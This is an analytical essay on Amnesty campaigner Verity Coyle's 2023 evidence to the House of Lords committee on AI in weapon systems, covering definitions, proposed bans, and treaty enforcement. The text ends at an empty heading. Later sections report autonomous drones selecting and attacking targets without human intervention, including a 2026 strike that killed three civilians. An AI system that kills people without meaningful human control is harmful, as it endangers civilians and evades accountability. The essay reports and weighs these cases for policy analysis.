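# Verity Coyle's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems

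## The Lords inquiry and the hearing of 27 April 2023

On 27 April 2023, Verity Coyle of the human rights organisation Amnesty International gave evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons to a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Coyle asked the UK to support a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapon systems and require human control over the rest. An autonomous weapon system (AWS), which campaigners call a killer robot, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments still disagree about the exact definition.

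The Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a House of Lords online summary of the report, calls for an "effective international instrument" on autonomous weapons but does not require it to be a treaty. The Government replied in February 2024.

### The Committee and its powers

The House appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Its formal remit, to consider the use of AI in weapon systems, was neutral. The Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* described the purpose as advising the Government on how to develop and use autonomous weapons, which implies that the UK will have them. The Committee invited written evidence from 6 March to 10 April and began its hearings in March. It heard 35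 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones.

Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer with no party allegiance) and former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, chaired the committee. It was a "special inquiry committee", which the Lords appoint for a fixed term to investigate one subject. According to the House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024), such a committee ends when it publishes its report, and a separate Liaison Committee handles any follow-up.

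A select committee has real power to obtain evidence but almost no power over policy. Under the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the House of Lords' procedural guide, a committee may "send for persons, papers and records", although witnesses normally come voluntarily and a formal summons is a last resort. A majority of members decides the report's text. Dissenters can move amendments and have the votes recorded, but they cannot publish a minority report.

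Ministers are then expected to reply to the committee in writing, though no committee can compel them to adopt its recommendations. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Select Committee?* describes the reply as a legal obligation. The Companion records only an undertaking by the Government to respond within two months "if possible". The Government replied on 21 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the two months ended. The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 on a motion to "take note" of it, which is not binding on anyone.

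Coyle could therefore hope to influence policy only by persuading peers who might then persuade ministers. She told the Committee that this approach had worked before, on the Arms Trade Treaty.

### The fourth evidence session

The hearing was the Committee's fourth. Coyle answered questions for about an hour and a half alongside two academics, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* says the hearing was about the ethical and human rights issues that autonomous weapons raise. The peers also asked about hacking, the use of AI in intelligence analysis, the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, and whether a treaty could restrain anyone who did not want to be restrained.

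The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) is the record of the hearing and covers Questions 43 to 63. Although the title describes the evidence as corrected, a note on the cover requires anyone who uses it publicly to point out that the peers and witnesses have not yet had a chance to correct it.

The Committee had 13 members, according to an article by one of them on the politics site PoliticsHome, and 13 attended. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) complains that they came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment". Much the same is true of most Lords committees, and this one included the Bishop of Coventry, but the complaint has some force where defence is concerned. Three of the peers who pressed the witnesses hardest had held senior posts in or over the armed forces:

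- Lord Houghton of Richmond, a crossbencher and career soldier, was Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, from 2013 to 2016.
- Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008.
- Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative, was minister for the armed forces from 1988 to 1993.

Houghton also had commercial ties to the field. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that in the April 2024 debate he declared advisory roles with the defence company Thales and the technology firms Tadaweb and Whitespace. In the same speech he urged the Government not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. At the hearing he told the witnesses that he too wanted to get rid of killer robots, but by exploiting AI as fully as possible.

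Clement-Jones had the longest record on AI policy of anyone on the Committee. He had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, which reported in 2018, and he co-chaired the parliamentary group that had heard both Coyle and Taddeo seven months before. He was present on 27 April but asked them no questions.

Taddeo is a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute who works on the ethics of digital technology. Blanchard is a political theorist who was then at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Both had links to defence money through ethics fellowships at the Turing connected with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Taddeo said that DSTL funded part of her research and called this a "clear, but not secret, conflict of interest".

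Taddeo also sat on the Ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. Browne used most of his time to ask how the Ministry chose the panel's members, whether anyone had asked them about their interests, and why the public could not read their advice. Taddeo replied that she had played no part in the selection and that the panel should be more open. She said its work so far had been to comment on drafts, in her own case often on particular words. She added that the panel had no veto and had not discussed autonomous weapons.

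Despite this sort of funding, Taddeo and Blanchard did not defend the Ministry's position. Taddeo spoke of an "astonishing regulatory gap" and wanted international rules, although she added that she was "not dogmatically against these weapons" and was open to compromise. Blanchard focused more on adapting existing checks than on new law, but he rejected the idea that the UK should lower its standards because China might. None of the witnesses argued that existing law was good enough. Houghton did, describing the battlefield as "a hugely regulated environment", and Hamilton doubted that the major powers would ever agree to anything new.

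### Coyle and Amnesty

Coyle introduced herself as a senior campaigner and adviser at Amnesty's international secretariat, where she worked on military, security and policing issues. The secretariat runs Amnesty's global work and is distinct from national branches such as Amnesty International UK, where she had earlier spent ten years. When a peer asked for her view of the UK's motives, she answered "I speak as Amnesty", and her evidence is best read as the organisation's settled position.

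Amnesty belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Stimson Center's undated biography, *Verity Coyle*, lists her as a member of the campaign's global steering committee. She was therefore an advocate with a stake in the outcome. She had also attended the UN talks for several years, which neither academic claimed to have done, so her account of what happened in them carries more weight.

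Coyle had already made much of this case in Parliament. On 7 September 2022 she spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers without a select committee's powers. Her statement appears in full in the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022), the brief that the group's secretariat published after the meeting. In it, she makes the same request for a treaty and puts the same emphasis on weapons that match sensor data against a target profile, the pattern that a weapon treats as a target. She goes further than in her oral answers of April 2023 on one subject, the UK policy paper of June 2022.

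Coyle has since left Amnesty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*, she is now deputy director for arms in its Crisis, Conflict and Arms division, and her work still includes autonomous weapons.

It is not clear whether Amnesty also sent the Committee written evidence, but another member of the coalition did. Minor (2023) submitted *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* for Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause, and argued that additional international law on autonomous weapons was necessary. Minor disclosed that Article 36's managing director, Richard Moyes, was the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots and a member of the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel. The panel therefore included a campaigner for a treaty as well as academics with defence funding.

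### The law behind the argument

Coyle based her case on two bodies of law. The first, international humanitarian law (IHL), governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither rule mentions any particular technology, so supporters of the existing law can argue that it already covers autonomous weapons.

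International human rights law (IHRL) applies in peace as well as war, and it binds police forces and border guards as well as armies. It is much stricter about killing than the law of armed conflict, which generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter on sight. Under IHRL, a police officer may intentionally kill only when there is no other way to protect life. Amnesty invoked both bodies of law because it expected the weapons to spread. Coyle told the peers that military equipment "eventually ends up in police forces", and gave tear gas as an example.

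She also raised the Martens clause, which is named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899 and still appears in modern treaties on war. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Coyle said that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine raised concerns under the principle of humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause could make a weapon unlawful without a specific ban or only helps to interpret existing rules. Campaigners would have less need for a new treaty if the stronger reading were settled.

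The organisation Article 36 is named after Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these Article 36 reviews themselves and need not publish the results. Houghton saw the reviews as the natural place to stop unacceptable weapons before they reached a commander.

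Blanchard pointed out two limits of weapons reviews. A review can establish only that a weapon is not inherently unlawful, and whether a given use is lawful still depends on the circumstances. An AI system may also receive upgrades that add functions the reviewers never saw. He said the US Department of Defense had dealt with this by requiring a new review after any "substantial" change, but had not specified what counts as substantial.

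States have held their main talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met under it in Geneva since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can veto a passage in a report or the opening of negotiations. Hamilton took this to mean that everyone must agree. Lisvane remarked that the Committee might have to reflect on the difference between consensus and unanimity. Consensus requires only that nobody formally objects, so a state with doubts can let a text pass by staying silent. The CCW also covers only armed conflict, not the police uses that worried Amnesty.

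Amnesty wanted these talks, or any others, to produce a "legally binding instrument", the diplomatic term for a treaty, rather than guidance or a political declaration.

### UK policy before the hearing

The Ministry of Defence had set out its position in June 2022, ten months before the hearing, in a Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy and an accompanying policy paper. "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", the policy paper, listed five ethical principles for military AI and announced the ethics panel. Browne read out a line from it saying that the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought this contradicted the panel's stated job of advising on the safe and responsible use of AI. Taddeo saw no contradiction, since the Ministry had convened the panel for the narrower task of commenting on the principles. Her explanation is plausible, but it means that the Ministry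 wrote its policy on the most contested use of military AI without consulting its own ethics advisers.

That policy ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under this standard, the kind and timing of human input depend on the weapon and its use, so a person might have to approve each strike in one setting but not in another. Amnesty preferred a standard of meaningful human control, under which people rather than software effectively decide when and against what force is used. Coyle had told the parliamentary group in September 2022 that the Government's recognition of a limit was "significant" but its wording "overly vague". She said the paper lacked two things that many states considered necessary for control: limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and users' understanding of what will trigger it. Blanchard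 told the Committee that the paper "leaves a lot to be done" by whoever must apply the principles.

The UK had no official working definition of an autonomous weapon either. In written evidence quoted in the House of Lords summary, the Ministry explained that a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" and might hinder international discussions. Taddeo had told the September 2022 meeting that she had compared 12 definitions from states and international bodies, and that some of them were unrealistic. Without a definition, a government can hardly say which weapons it has ruled out.

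The UK did not support a treaty, though it took an active part in the Geneva talks and submitted papers to them. At the hearing, Coyle credited it with defending campaigners' right to attend when some governments wanted to exclude them. She attributed its reluctance to support a treaty largely to its ambition to lead the world in technology, which she thought clear rules would help it achieve. The policy paper did not cover whether the UK considered it acceptable for a machine to identify human beings and automatically fire on them, so Coyle had ended her September 2022 statement with that question for parliamentarians to put to ministers.

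## Which weapons Amnesty wanted banned, and why

### The definition

Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, began with what he called "this wretched business of definition". In the transcript that the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) published, he asks Coyle what a killer robot is and whether anyone can name one already in operation. Coyle defined it as "a system that uses sensors to determine when and where force will occur". She then described how such a system works:

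1. Sensors gather information.
2. Software calculates whether the information matches a target profile that someone has set in advance.
3. If it does, the system applies force, and no human intervenes at that step.

One person writes the profile, and another switches the weapon on and sends it to an area, but no one chooses the specific target or the moment of the strike.

Minor, whose written evidence for Article 36 uses almost the same definition, points out that a target profile only approximates a human concept. "Enemy air defences", for example, might become a certain kind of radar signal. The weapon will then target anything that gives off that signal, including things its user never meant to hit. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and veteran of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, made this point to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on 8 June. He said that when a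 weapon homes in on radar, the radar is assumed to belong to an anti-aircraft battery, but it "could be on top of a hospital roof".

Coyle defined a process rather than listing banned models because armed forces were adding autonomy to more and more of their equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had told the Geneva talks in August 2021 that autonomy in selecting and attacking targets could be added to any weapon. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a student case study by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces the statement. A list of models would soon go out of date, and it would be hard to apply to a drone that a soldier can fly by hand one day and leave to find its own targets the next.

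Coyle's definition has the drawback of being broad. It does not mention AI, so it covers some old weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any radar it detects. Taddeo told the peers that autonomy alone was not the problem, since armies already had plenty of automatic weapons. She was more worried by systems that learn and adapt. Sharkey would keep the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons to which people have delegated the decision to kill, and leave out those that only sense and react to military objects. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who appeared beside Sharkey, said that missile defences fit the definition but that his organisation did not want to ban them.

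Moyes's approach is tidier. The definition identifies which weapons need rules, and separate tests decide which of them to ban. Coyle took the same approach but blurred it when she told Grocott that the parts of the process would soon "come together". By her own definition, they had done so decades earlier. Hamilton immediately noticed the discrepancy and asked about a gun already on Royal Navy ships.

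### The grounds for a ban

Coyle told the Committee that lethality was not the only measure of danger. She said a swarm of drones that immobilised people and automated surveillance could be "highly oppressive" and violate a range of human rights without killing anyone, though she did not claim that anyone had built one. The example explains why Amnesty's definition refers to force and not to lethal force. At the 2023 Geneva talks, the UK had supported a US paper that described autonomous weapons as engaging targets "with lethal force", which would exclude the swarm. Minor objected to the word "lethal" because any weapon can kill, so the word does not distinguish one kind from another.

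Coyle invoked the rights to life and to a remedy, and the principle of human dignity. For use outside armed conflict, she added the right to security of person and the prohibition of torture and other ill-treatment. An ordinary rifle also threatens the right to life, so her argument depends on what changes when software makes the final choice.

One objection concerns dignity, which Coyle raised together with the Martens clause. Explaining it more fully in June, Moyes said there was "something fundamentally dehumanising" about reducing people to data and killing them when no human has engaged with the decision to use force on that specific person. This objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

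Coyle's next premise was that AI can bring "unpredictability, opacity and bias" into weapons. When Lord Mitchell asked about AI in intelligence analysis, she said the same problems arose wherever the analysis informed targeting. Training data might under-represent some groups, and it might be impossible to find out how the system reached a result. Taddeo considered the unpredictability intrinsic to the technology and thought better knowledge would not remove it.

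Moyes showed how bias could enter a target profile. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on the circumstances, and carrying a gun is not always enough. A profile of a "combatant" has to rely on what sensors can pick up, so it might select people by age, sex or skin colour. Sharkey told a story about US marines in Afghanistan who were about to fire on a group of insurgents, saw that they were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. He said that an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them, and that if someone trained it to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries sign up to draw legal red lines*, a press release on a regional conference in Costa Rica, adds that autonomous weapons cannot analyse people's intentions or refuse an illegal order.

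Coyle also spoke of "fundamental accountability gaps". Taddeo set out the reasoning behind this. We hold someone responsible for an outcome by tracing it back to what they intended. If nobody could have predicted what the system would do, it is hard to say that its designer, developer or user intended the result. The large, changing teams that build AI make the tracing harder still. Victims' right to a remedy depends on there being somebody to hold to account.

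Coyle concluded that without meaningful human control, autonomous weapons "cannot be used in compliance" with either body of law. Her premises about error don't support a conclusion that strong. Taddeo said that a fully autonomous weapon might carry little risk of indiscriminate harm in submarine warfare, where few things can confuse it. Unpredictability and bias are reasons to keep such weapons out of cities, but to rule them out everywhere, Amnesty needs the premises about dignity and accountability, which are the ones critics dispute.

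### The case against the accountability and dignity premises

The international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu makes the best case for the opposing view in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021). He argues that there is no accountability gap, because commanders answer for every weapon they employ, including one that operates without supervision. They can meet their duties by restricting where and when it operates, for instance to areas where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep them out. Nobody then needs to make a judgement at the moment of the strike. At the hearing, Houghton similarly said that legal responsibility stays with whoever delegated authority to the system.

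Taddeo replied that an officer might have to answer for something "that they do not control, that they do not understand". That officer might not deserve the blame, and punishing them would do little to prevent the next mistake, but this does not show that nobody could be held legally responsible. Nasu's answer works only if the commander can predict the weapon's behaviour well enough to choose suitable limits. The two sides therefore disagree less about accountability than they seem to. Nasu thinks existing duties already require those limits, while Amnesty wants a treaty to spell them out.

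The dispute over dignity is more fundamental. Nasu points out that long-range weapons have killed people for generations without anyone considering the victims as individuals. He asks why a drone that picks out fighters accurately would be less humane than artillery that hits everyone in an area. Moyes would answer that a human being should engage with the decision to kill a specific person. But a gun crew shelling a map reference does not do that either, so by this standard much of ordinary warfare seems wrong too.

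Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested in a 2013 report that Rešlová reproduces that if machines could be made to obey the laws of war better than people do, there might even be a duty to use them. In that case, Amnesty's worries about error would no longer apply, and dignity would be its only remaining argument for the ban.

Moyes conceded to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a ban on targeting people was less of a "straightforward interpretation of existing rules" than his other proposals. He called the ban precautionary. That seems the better defence, because it requires proof only that societies have good reason not to start letting algorithms kill people, not that death by algorithm is worse than death by shellfire. Nasu also partly supports Amnesty's case. He accepts that a drone may fail to recognise soldiers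 who are wounded or trying to surrender. Using one while knowing that it cannot spare them may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is already illegal. This is a stronger argument than the one from dignity, though better recognition software would weaken it.

### The proposed rule

Coyle set out Amnesty's rule in her answers to Hamilton and Baroness Hodgson. It would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest:

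- **Banned because nobody can control them:** systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control. Her examples were systems that use machine learning to change "mission critical parameters" independently, and systems whose target profiles, area of operation or period of activation are too broad for predictable results.
- **Banned because of their target:** systems that target people. Coyle asked for "a complete ban on autonomous weapons systems being able to target human beings".
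- **Permitted under conditions:** other systems, over which states would have a positive duty to maintain meaningful human control. She said that certain missile defences, for example, should undergo "rigorous and frequent testing and oversight" and have narrow limits on the military objects they target, the area they cover and the time they stay active.

Coyle's evidence as a whole makes clear that she wanted a ban on weapons that were either uncontrollable or aimed at people, although in one sentence she joined the two grounds with "and", as if a weapon had to meet both.

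Meaningful human control would require the two things that Coyle had found missing from the UK policy paper: limits on time and area, and users who understand what will trigger the weapon. Minor adds that users must also know which unintended objects match the profile where the weapon operates. The limits are needed because a commander has to judge proportionality on the facts of a particular place and time, and that judgement becomes less reliable as the weapon flies further and stays up longer.

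No witness set a limit on how long a weapon should be allowed to search for targets. Moyes placed the HAROP, a munition that can search an area for targets over a significant period, "on the boundaries" of what was acceptable. He was not sure that any existing weapon plainly failed the control test. He thought rules should describe what users must be able to do and avoid naming particular technologies. Such rules would last longer, but the people applying them would have to decide the hard cases.

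The ban on targeting people is easier to apply, although Coyle's phrase "being able to" makes it very wide. Moyes told the peers about sentry guns on the Korean border that can fire on people autonomously but do not operate in that mode. He would prohibit them if anyone used them that way. Coyle's wording could prohibit them even if nobody did. Hamilton asked Moyes whether he would still hold that position if North Korea built an identical system, and Moyes said he thought so. He admitted that such guns had military uses but compared them to anti-personnel landmines, which most states have given up.

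### "Involvement" and "control"

In the last minutes of the hearing, Coyle called the Government's opposition to systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" a step in the right direction, but she wanted to replace "involvement" with "control". She also wanted the policy to make the lack of such control a defining feature of prohibited weapons.

An engineer who tests the software, an officer who approves the mission and an operator who watches a screen can all be involved without any of them being able to decide what the weapon hits, or to stop it. Even someone with the power to refuse may not use it. Taddeo warned that people under stress tend to accept what a machine suggests unless they have proper training and know they are allowed to disagree.

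However, adopting the word "control" would not settle much by itself. Minor considered the two phrases "similar in content" and complained mainly that the Government had not filled in the detail. Her questions for the Government included whether users should be allowed to deploy a system if they knew what it was meant to attack but not which physical characteristics would trigger it, and whether they should set the number of times it could apply force in a single attack.

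### The Kargu-2

When Grocott asked for an example of a weapon that was "nearly there", Coyle named the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM that explodes close to its target. She said its operators could turn its autonomous functions on and off, and that the world was "on a razor's edge". Blanchard said that a UN report had identified its use as the first use of an autonomous weapon, but that nobody knew whether the drones had been in an autonomous setting.

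The report, by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), described a 2020 offensive by forces loyal to the UN-backed government against those of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. KPBS (2021) explained that such a weapon can guide itself once someone has fired it.

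This is weaker evidence than Blanchard's summary suggests. Because of the "or", the passage does not make clear which weapons attacked whom, and a drone that can work without a data link may still have had one. The passage does not call the episode a first or report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The "significant casualties" it mentions were losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. An article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints wrongly applies the phrase to his forces. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel lists the Kargu-2 simply as a "loitering munition", a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target.

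STM, the drone's manufacturer, had advertised machine learning that let the drone respond to targets, including people. After the UN report, it denied that capability, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Blanchard had told the peers that companies follow this pattern, marketing a system as fully autonomous because that helps sales, then revising the claim once it attracts publicity.

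Amnesty's rule would make the Kargu-2 illegal when it is left to find and attack people, but not when it is under manual control, because it would not then be an autonomous weapon. This distinction would be hard to apply in practice. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

Better evidence has since come from Ukraine. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a New Scientist report about an experiment near Bakhmut some two years earlier. Drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi says in the report that the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without human intervention. People later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The technology is not widely used. Kokhanovskyi's account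 matches each step of the process Coyle described, though he is a developer describing his own side's weapon.

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia computing module and still-readable object-recognition code. This is much more physical evidence than anyone had on the Kargu-2, although the investigators belong to one side in the war.

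The Zaporizhzhia drone is also an awkward case for Amnesty's rule. If it was searching for a petrol station, the ban on systems that target people would not apply. Only the vaguer test of human control could prohibit it.

Coyle's prediction that such weapons would soon be in use has held up well. In November 2026, an Amnesty programme director called them "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

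### Phalanx and the pilot

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20mm gun that serves as a warship's last line of defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15*, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy* gives its rate of fire as up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The Ministry calls the gun "fully automatic" but says it works under a trained operator. The operator decides when to switch it on, but has little time to make any other decision when a sea-skimming missile approaches.

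Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx. She set out Amnesty's rule, including the ban on targeting people, and suggested that Phalanx was a different kind of weapon. Hamilton replied that an aircraft attacking a Royal Navy ship "would have a human being in it". Coyle said that missile control systems already operated under humanitarian law. Lisvane, in the chair, took this to mean that she would ban Phalanx, and she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

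A few questions later, Coyle went back to the subject and said "I misspoke". She explained that Phalanx works within a defined time and space, that its operators can switch it on and off, and that it does not learn or change its parameters while operating. It would therefore come under the duty of human control and not under the ban.

The correction keeps Phalanx outside the proposed bans, as Amnesty needed, since few navies would accept a treaty that took away their missile defences. But it does not answer Hamilton, because everything Coyle listed shows that people can control the gun, which nobody had disputed. Hamilton's point was about the other ban, on targeting people, which even a predictable gun could still breach by firing at a piloted aircraft.

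One available answer was the ICRC's 2021 proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force "against persons directly as opposed to against objects". Minor, writing in the same month as the hearing, would ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Phalanx is triggered by a fast-moving object on radar and would fire at it whether or not anyone was on board, although a pilot may die as a result. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same words as Minor, and it leaves anti-vehicle mines legal even though they kill drivers.

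This version preserves the rule but somewhat weakens the dignity premise. The pilot dies without any human having considered them individually, which is what Moyes found dehumanising. Amnesty could reply that the pilot is flying a weapon at a ship, and that the machine assessed the aircraft and not the person. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the objection narrower than a general objection to machines making life-and-death decisions.

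The distinction between people and objects is also open to abuse. An army could write a profile for rifles and claim that its drones attacked only objects, although nearly every rifle on a battlefield has someone holding it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a wider ban that may be meant to close this gap. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that it would cover autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The words "in practice" would cover the rifle-hunting drone, and might also cover Phalanx unless the drafters added an exception for crewed military aircraft.

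## Whether a treaty was needed and could work

The peers mostly challenged Coyle on practical grounds. They doubted that the world needed new law on autonomous weapons, or that new law would restrain the countries that mattered most.

### Existing law

Coyle told Grocott that IHL was "not sufficient" because such combinations of systems did not exist when states wrote it. As stated, the argument is weak, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the established principles of IHL cover both nuclear weapons and future weapons. States also created Article 36 reviews because they expected new kinds of weapon.

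A better argument for new law is that existing law is not specific. A commander must judge whether an attack is proportionate, but no treaty specifies how much the commander must know about when, where and against what an autonomous weapon will fire. Nasu thinks commanders can work out the necessary limits from their existing duties. But different armed forces may work them out differently, and the least strict interpretation may spread.

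Houghton made the fullest case for the existing rules. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said that AI could inform a decision, carry it out or make it. Voice and face recognition might help to confirm who a target is, while a targeting board chaired by a minister or senior officer decides whether to attack. AI could carry out a decision when a person launches a missile loaded with a target's electronic signature and leaves it to find the target. AI makes the decision in a ship's self-defence system such as Phalanx. Houghton thought that targeting directives, rules of engagement and good training already governed all three uses. He said killer robots "would be regulated out at a higher level".

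He favoured external review boards, which could approve fully AI-enabled weapons that had shown, say, a 99.9% fail-safe record in repeated tests. Taddeo agreed with the idea but said nobody yet had the criteria such a board would need. She wanted engineers to turn words like "transparency" into measurable thresholds, and warned that making a system more transparent could make it less effective. Blanchard set aside the question of whether new regulation was needed and said much of the work would be adapting existing frameworks. He said a ship's system that detects something metal moving at 600 miles an hour has probably identified the right thing, but that no single measure would suit every weapon.

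Coyle did not answer this question or reply to the best argument against her position. Time was short, and Lisvane moved on after the two academics had spoken.

Coyle could have replied that Houghton was describing well-run armed forces. Only a minority of states are known to review their weapons, and a treaty would matter most for the others. A weapon that met his 99.9% figure would still fail about ten times in 10,000 uses. That record would also hold only in conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. Still, Houghton was right that a treaty would not remove the need for this technical work, because someone would have to set the same thresholds to apply it.

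### Police use

Coyle's second reason for thinking the law inadequate was that the CCW talks left out policing. She said that police now used tear gas and kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, in ways their designers never intended, and that in many cases this amounted to torture or other ill-treatment.

Her history is slightly oversimplified. French police had tear gas before the First World War, and the British Army introduced rubber bullets in Northern Ireland in 1970 specifically to control crowds. But tear gas supports her legal point more strongly than she showed. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters. An agreement on autonomous weapons that covered only armed conflict could leave the same gap.

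Human rights law already binds the police, so the gap would be a lack of detail, as it is in war. This would be harder to excuse in policing, because a police officer can rarely claim to need a machine's reaction time. None of the peers took up the subject. A treaty that covered policing would probably be harder to negotiate, because governments regard policing as their own business.

### The one-word answer

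Coyle said no when Lord Sarfraz, a Conservative, asked whether she could see a way that people could say in five years' time that AI and autonomous weapons had made the world "a safer, better and brighter place".

Coyle then added that the world could act responsibly by creating new law. In the same answer she accepted Phalanx, which is meant to save the lives of a ship's crew. One can want to keep some defensive weapons and still expect autonomous weapons to do more harm than good overall. But Coyle did not weigh the harms against the benefits, or consider Heyns's suggestion that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

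### Enforcement and the treaties Coyle cited

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, another Conservative, doubted that international rules would have much effect. He pointed to allegations of tens of thousands of war crimes in Ukraine and wondered whether anyone would successfully prosecute them. Coyle replied that he could ask the same about any international rule. "No international norm is universally complied with," she said, but they all set benchmarks and can stigmatise those who break them. She cited the treaties on chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. She said the aim was to drive out the worst systems over the long term, until only "a handful of wrong actors" used them. A treaty could also set up monitoring and information sharing to curb unlawful transfers.

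The record of the 1997 landmine treaty partly supports Coyle. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The stigma Coyle described seems to have restrained even the United States, which never joined the treaty but barely used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

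The best evidence for the peers' side of the argument came after the hearing in April 2023, so Coyle could not have known about it. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The withdrawals were not inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the landmine treaty, as did the great majority of members. But five democracies that had given up a weapon wanted it back once they felt threatened by a neighbour that had kept it.

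Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Many armies that gave up mines thought they could manage without them, but they expect autonomy to become more useful, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, Russia and China, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators found that it kept using chemical weapons. The convention's inspectors can measure a tank of nerve agent, but they would have much more trouble checking for autonomy, which may be only a software setting on an otherwise legal drone.

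Fairfax raised a similar problem when he asked how anyone would prove that a totally autonomous weapon had caused a bad outcome. Taddeo hoped that armed forces kept good enough records to show whether a person or a weapon had made the mistake, even if nobody could explain why the weapon had made it. However, those records belong to the army under suspicion. Wreckage may sometimes help, as it did for investigators in Ukraine after the Zaporizhzhia strike, but a treaty could hardly depend on it.

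Taddeo defended the value of law on other grounds. She said that Russia's routine breaches in Ukraine had not led anyone to question the rules, and that without those rules there would be no prospect of holding "the villains" to account. That is true, but it supports having rules to judge people by afterwards. Coyle made the more ambitious claim that a treaty would change what states built and used.

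### Weapons built in a shed, and rivals who don't sign

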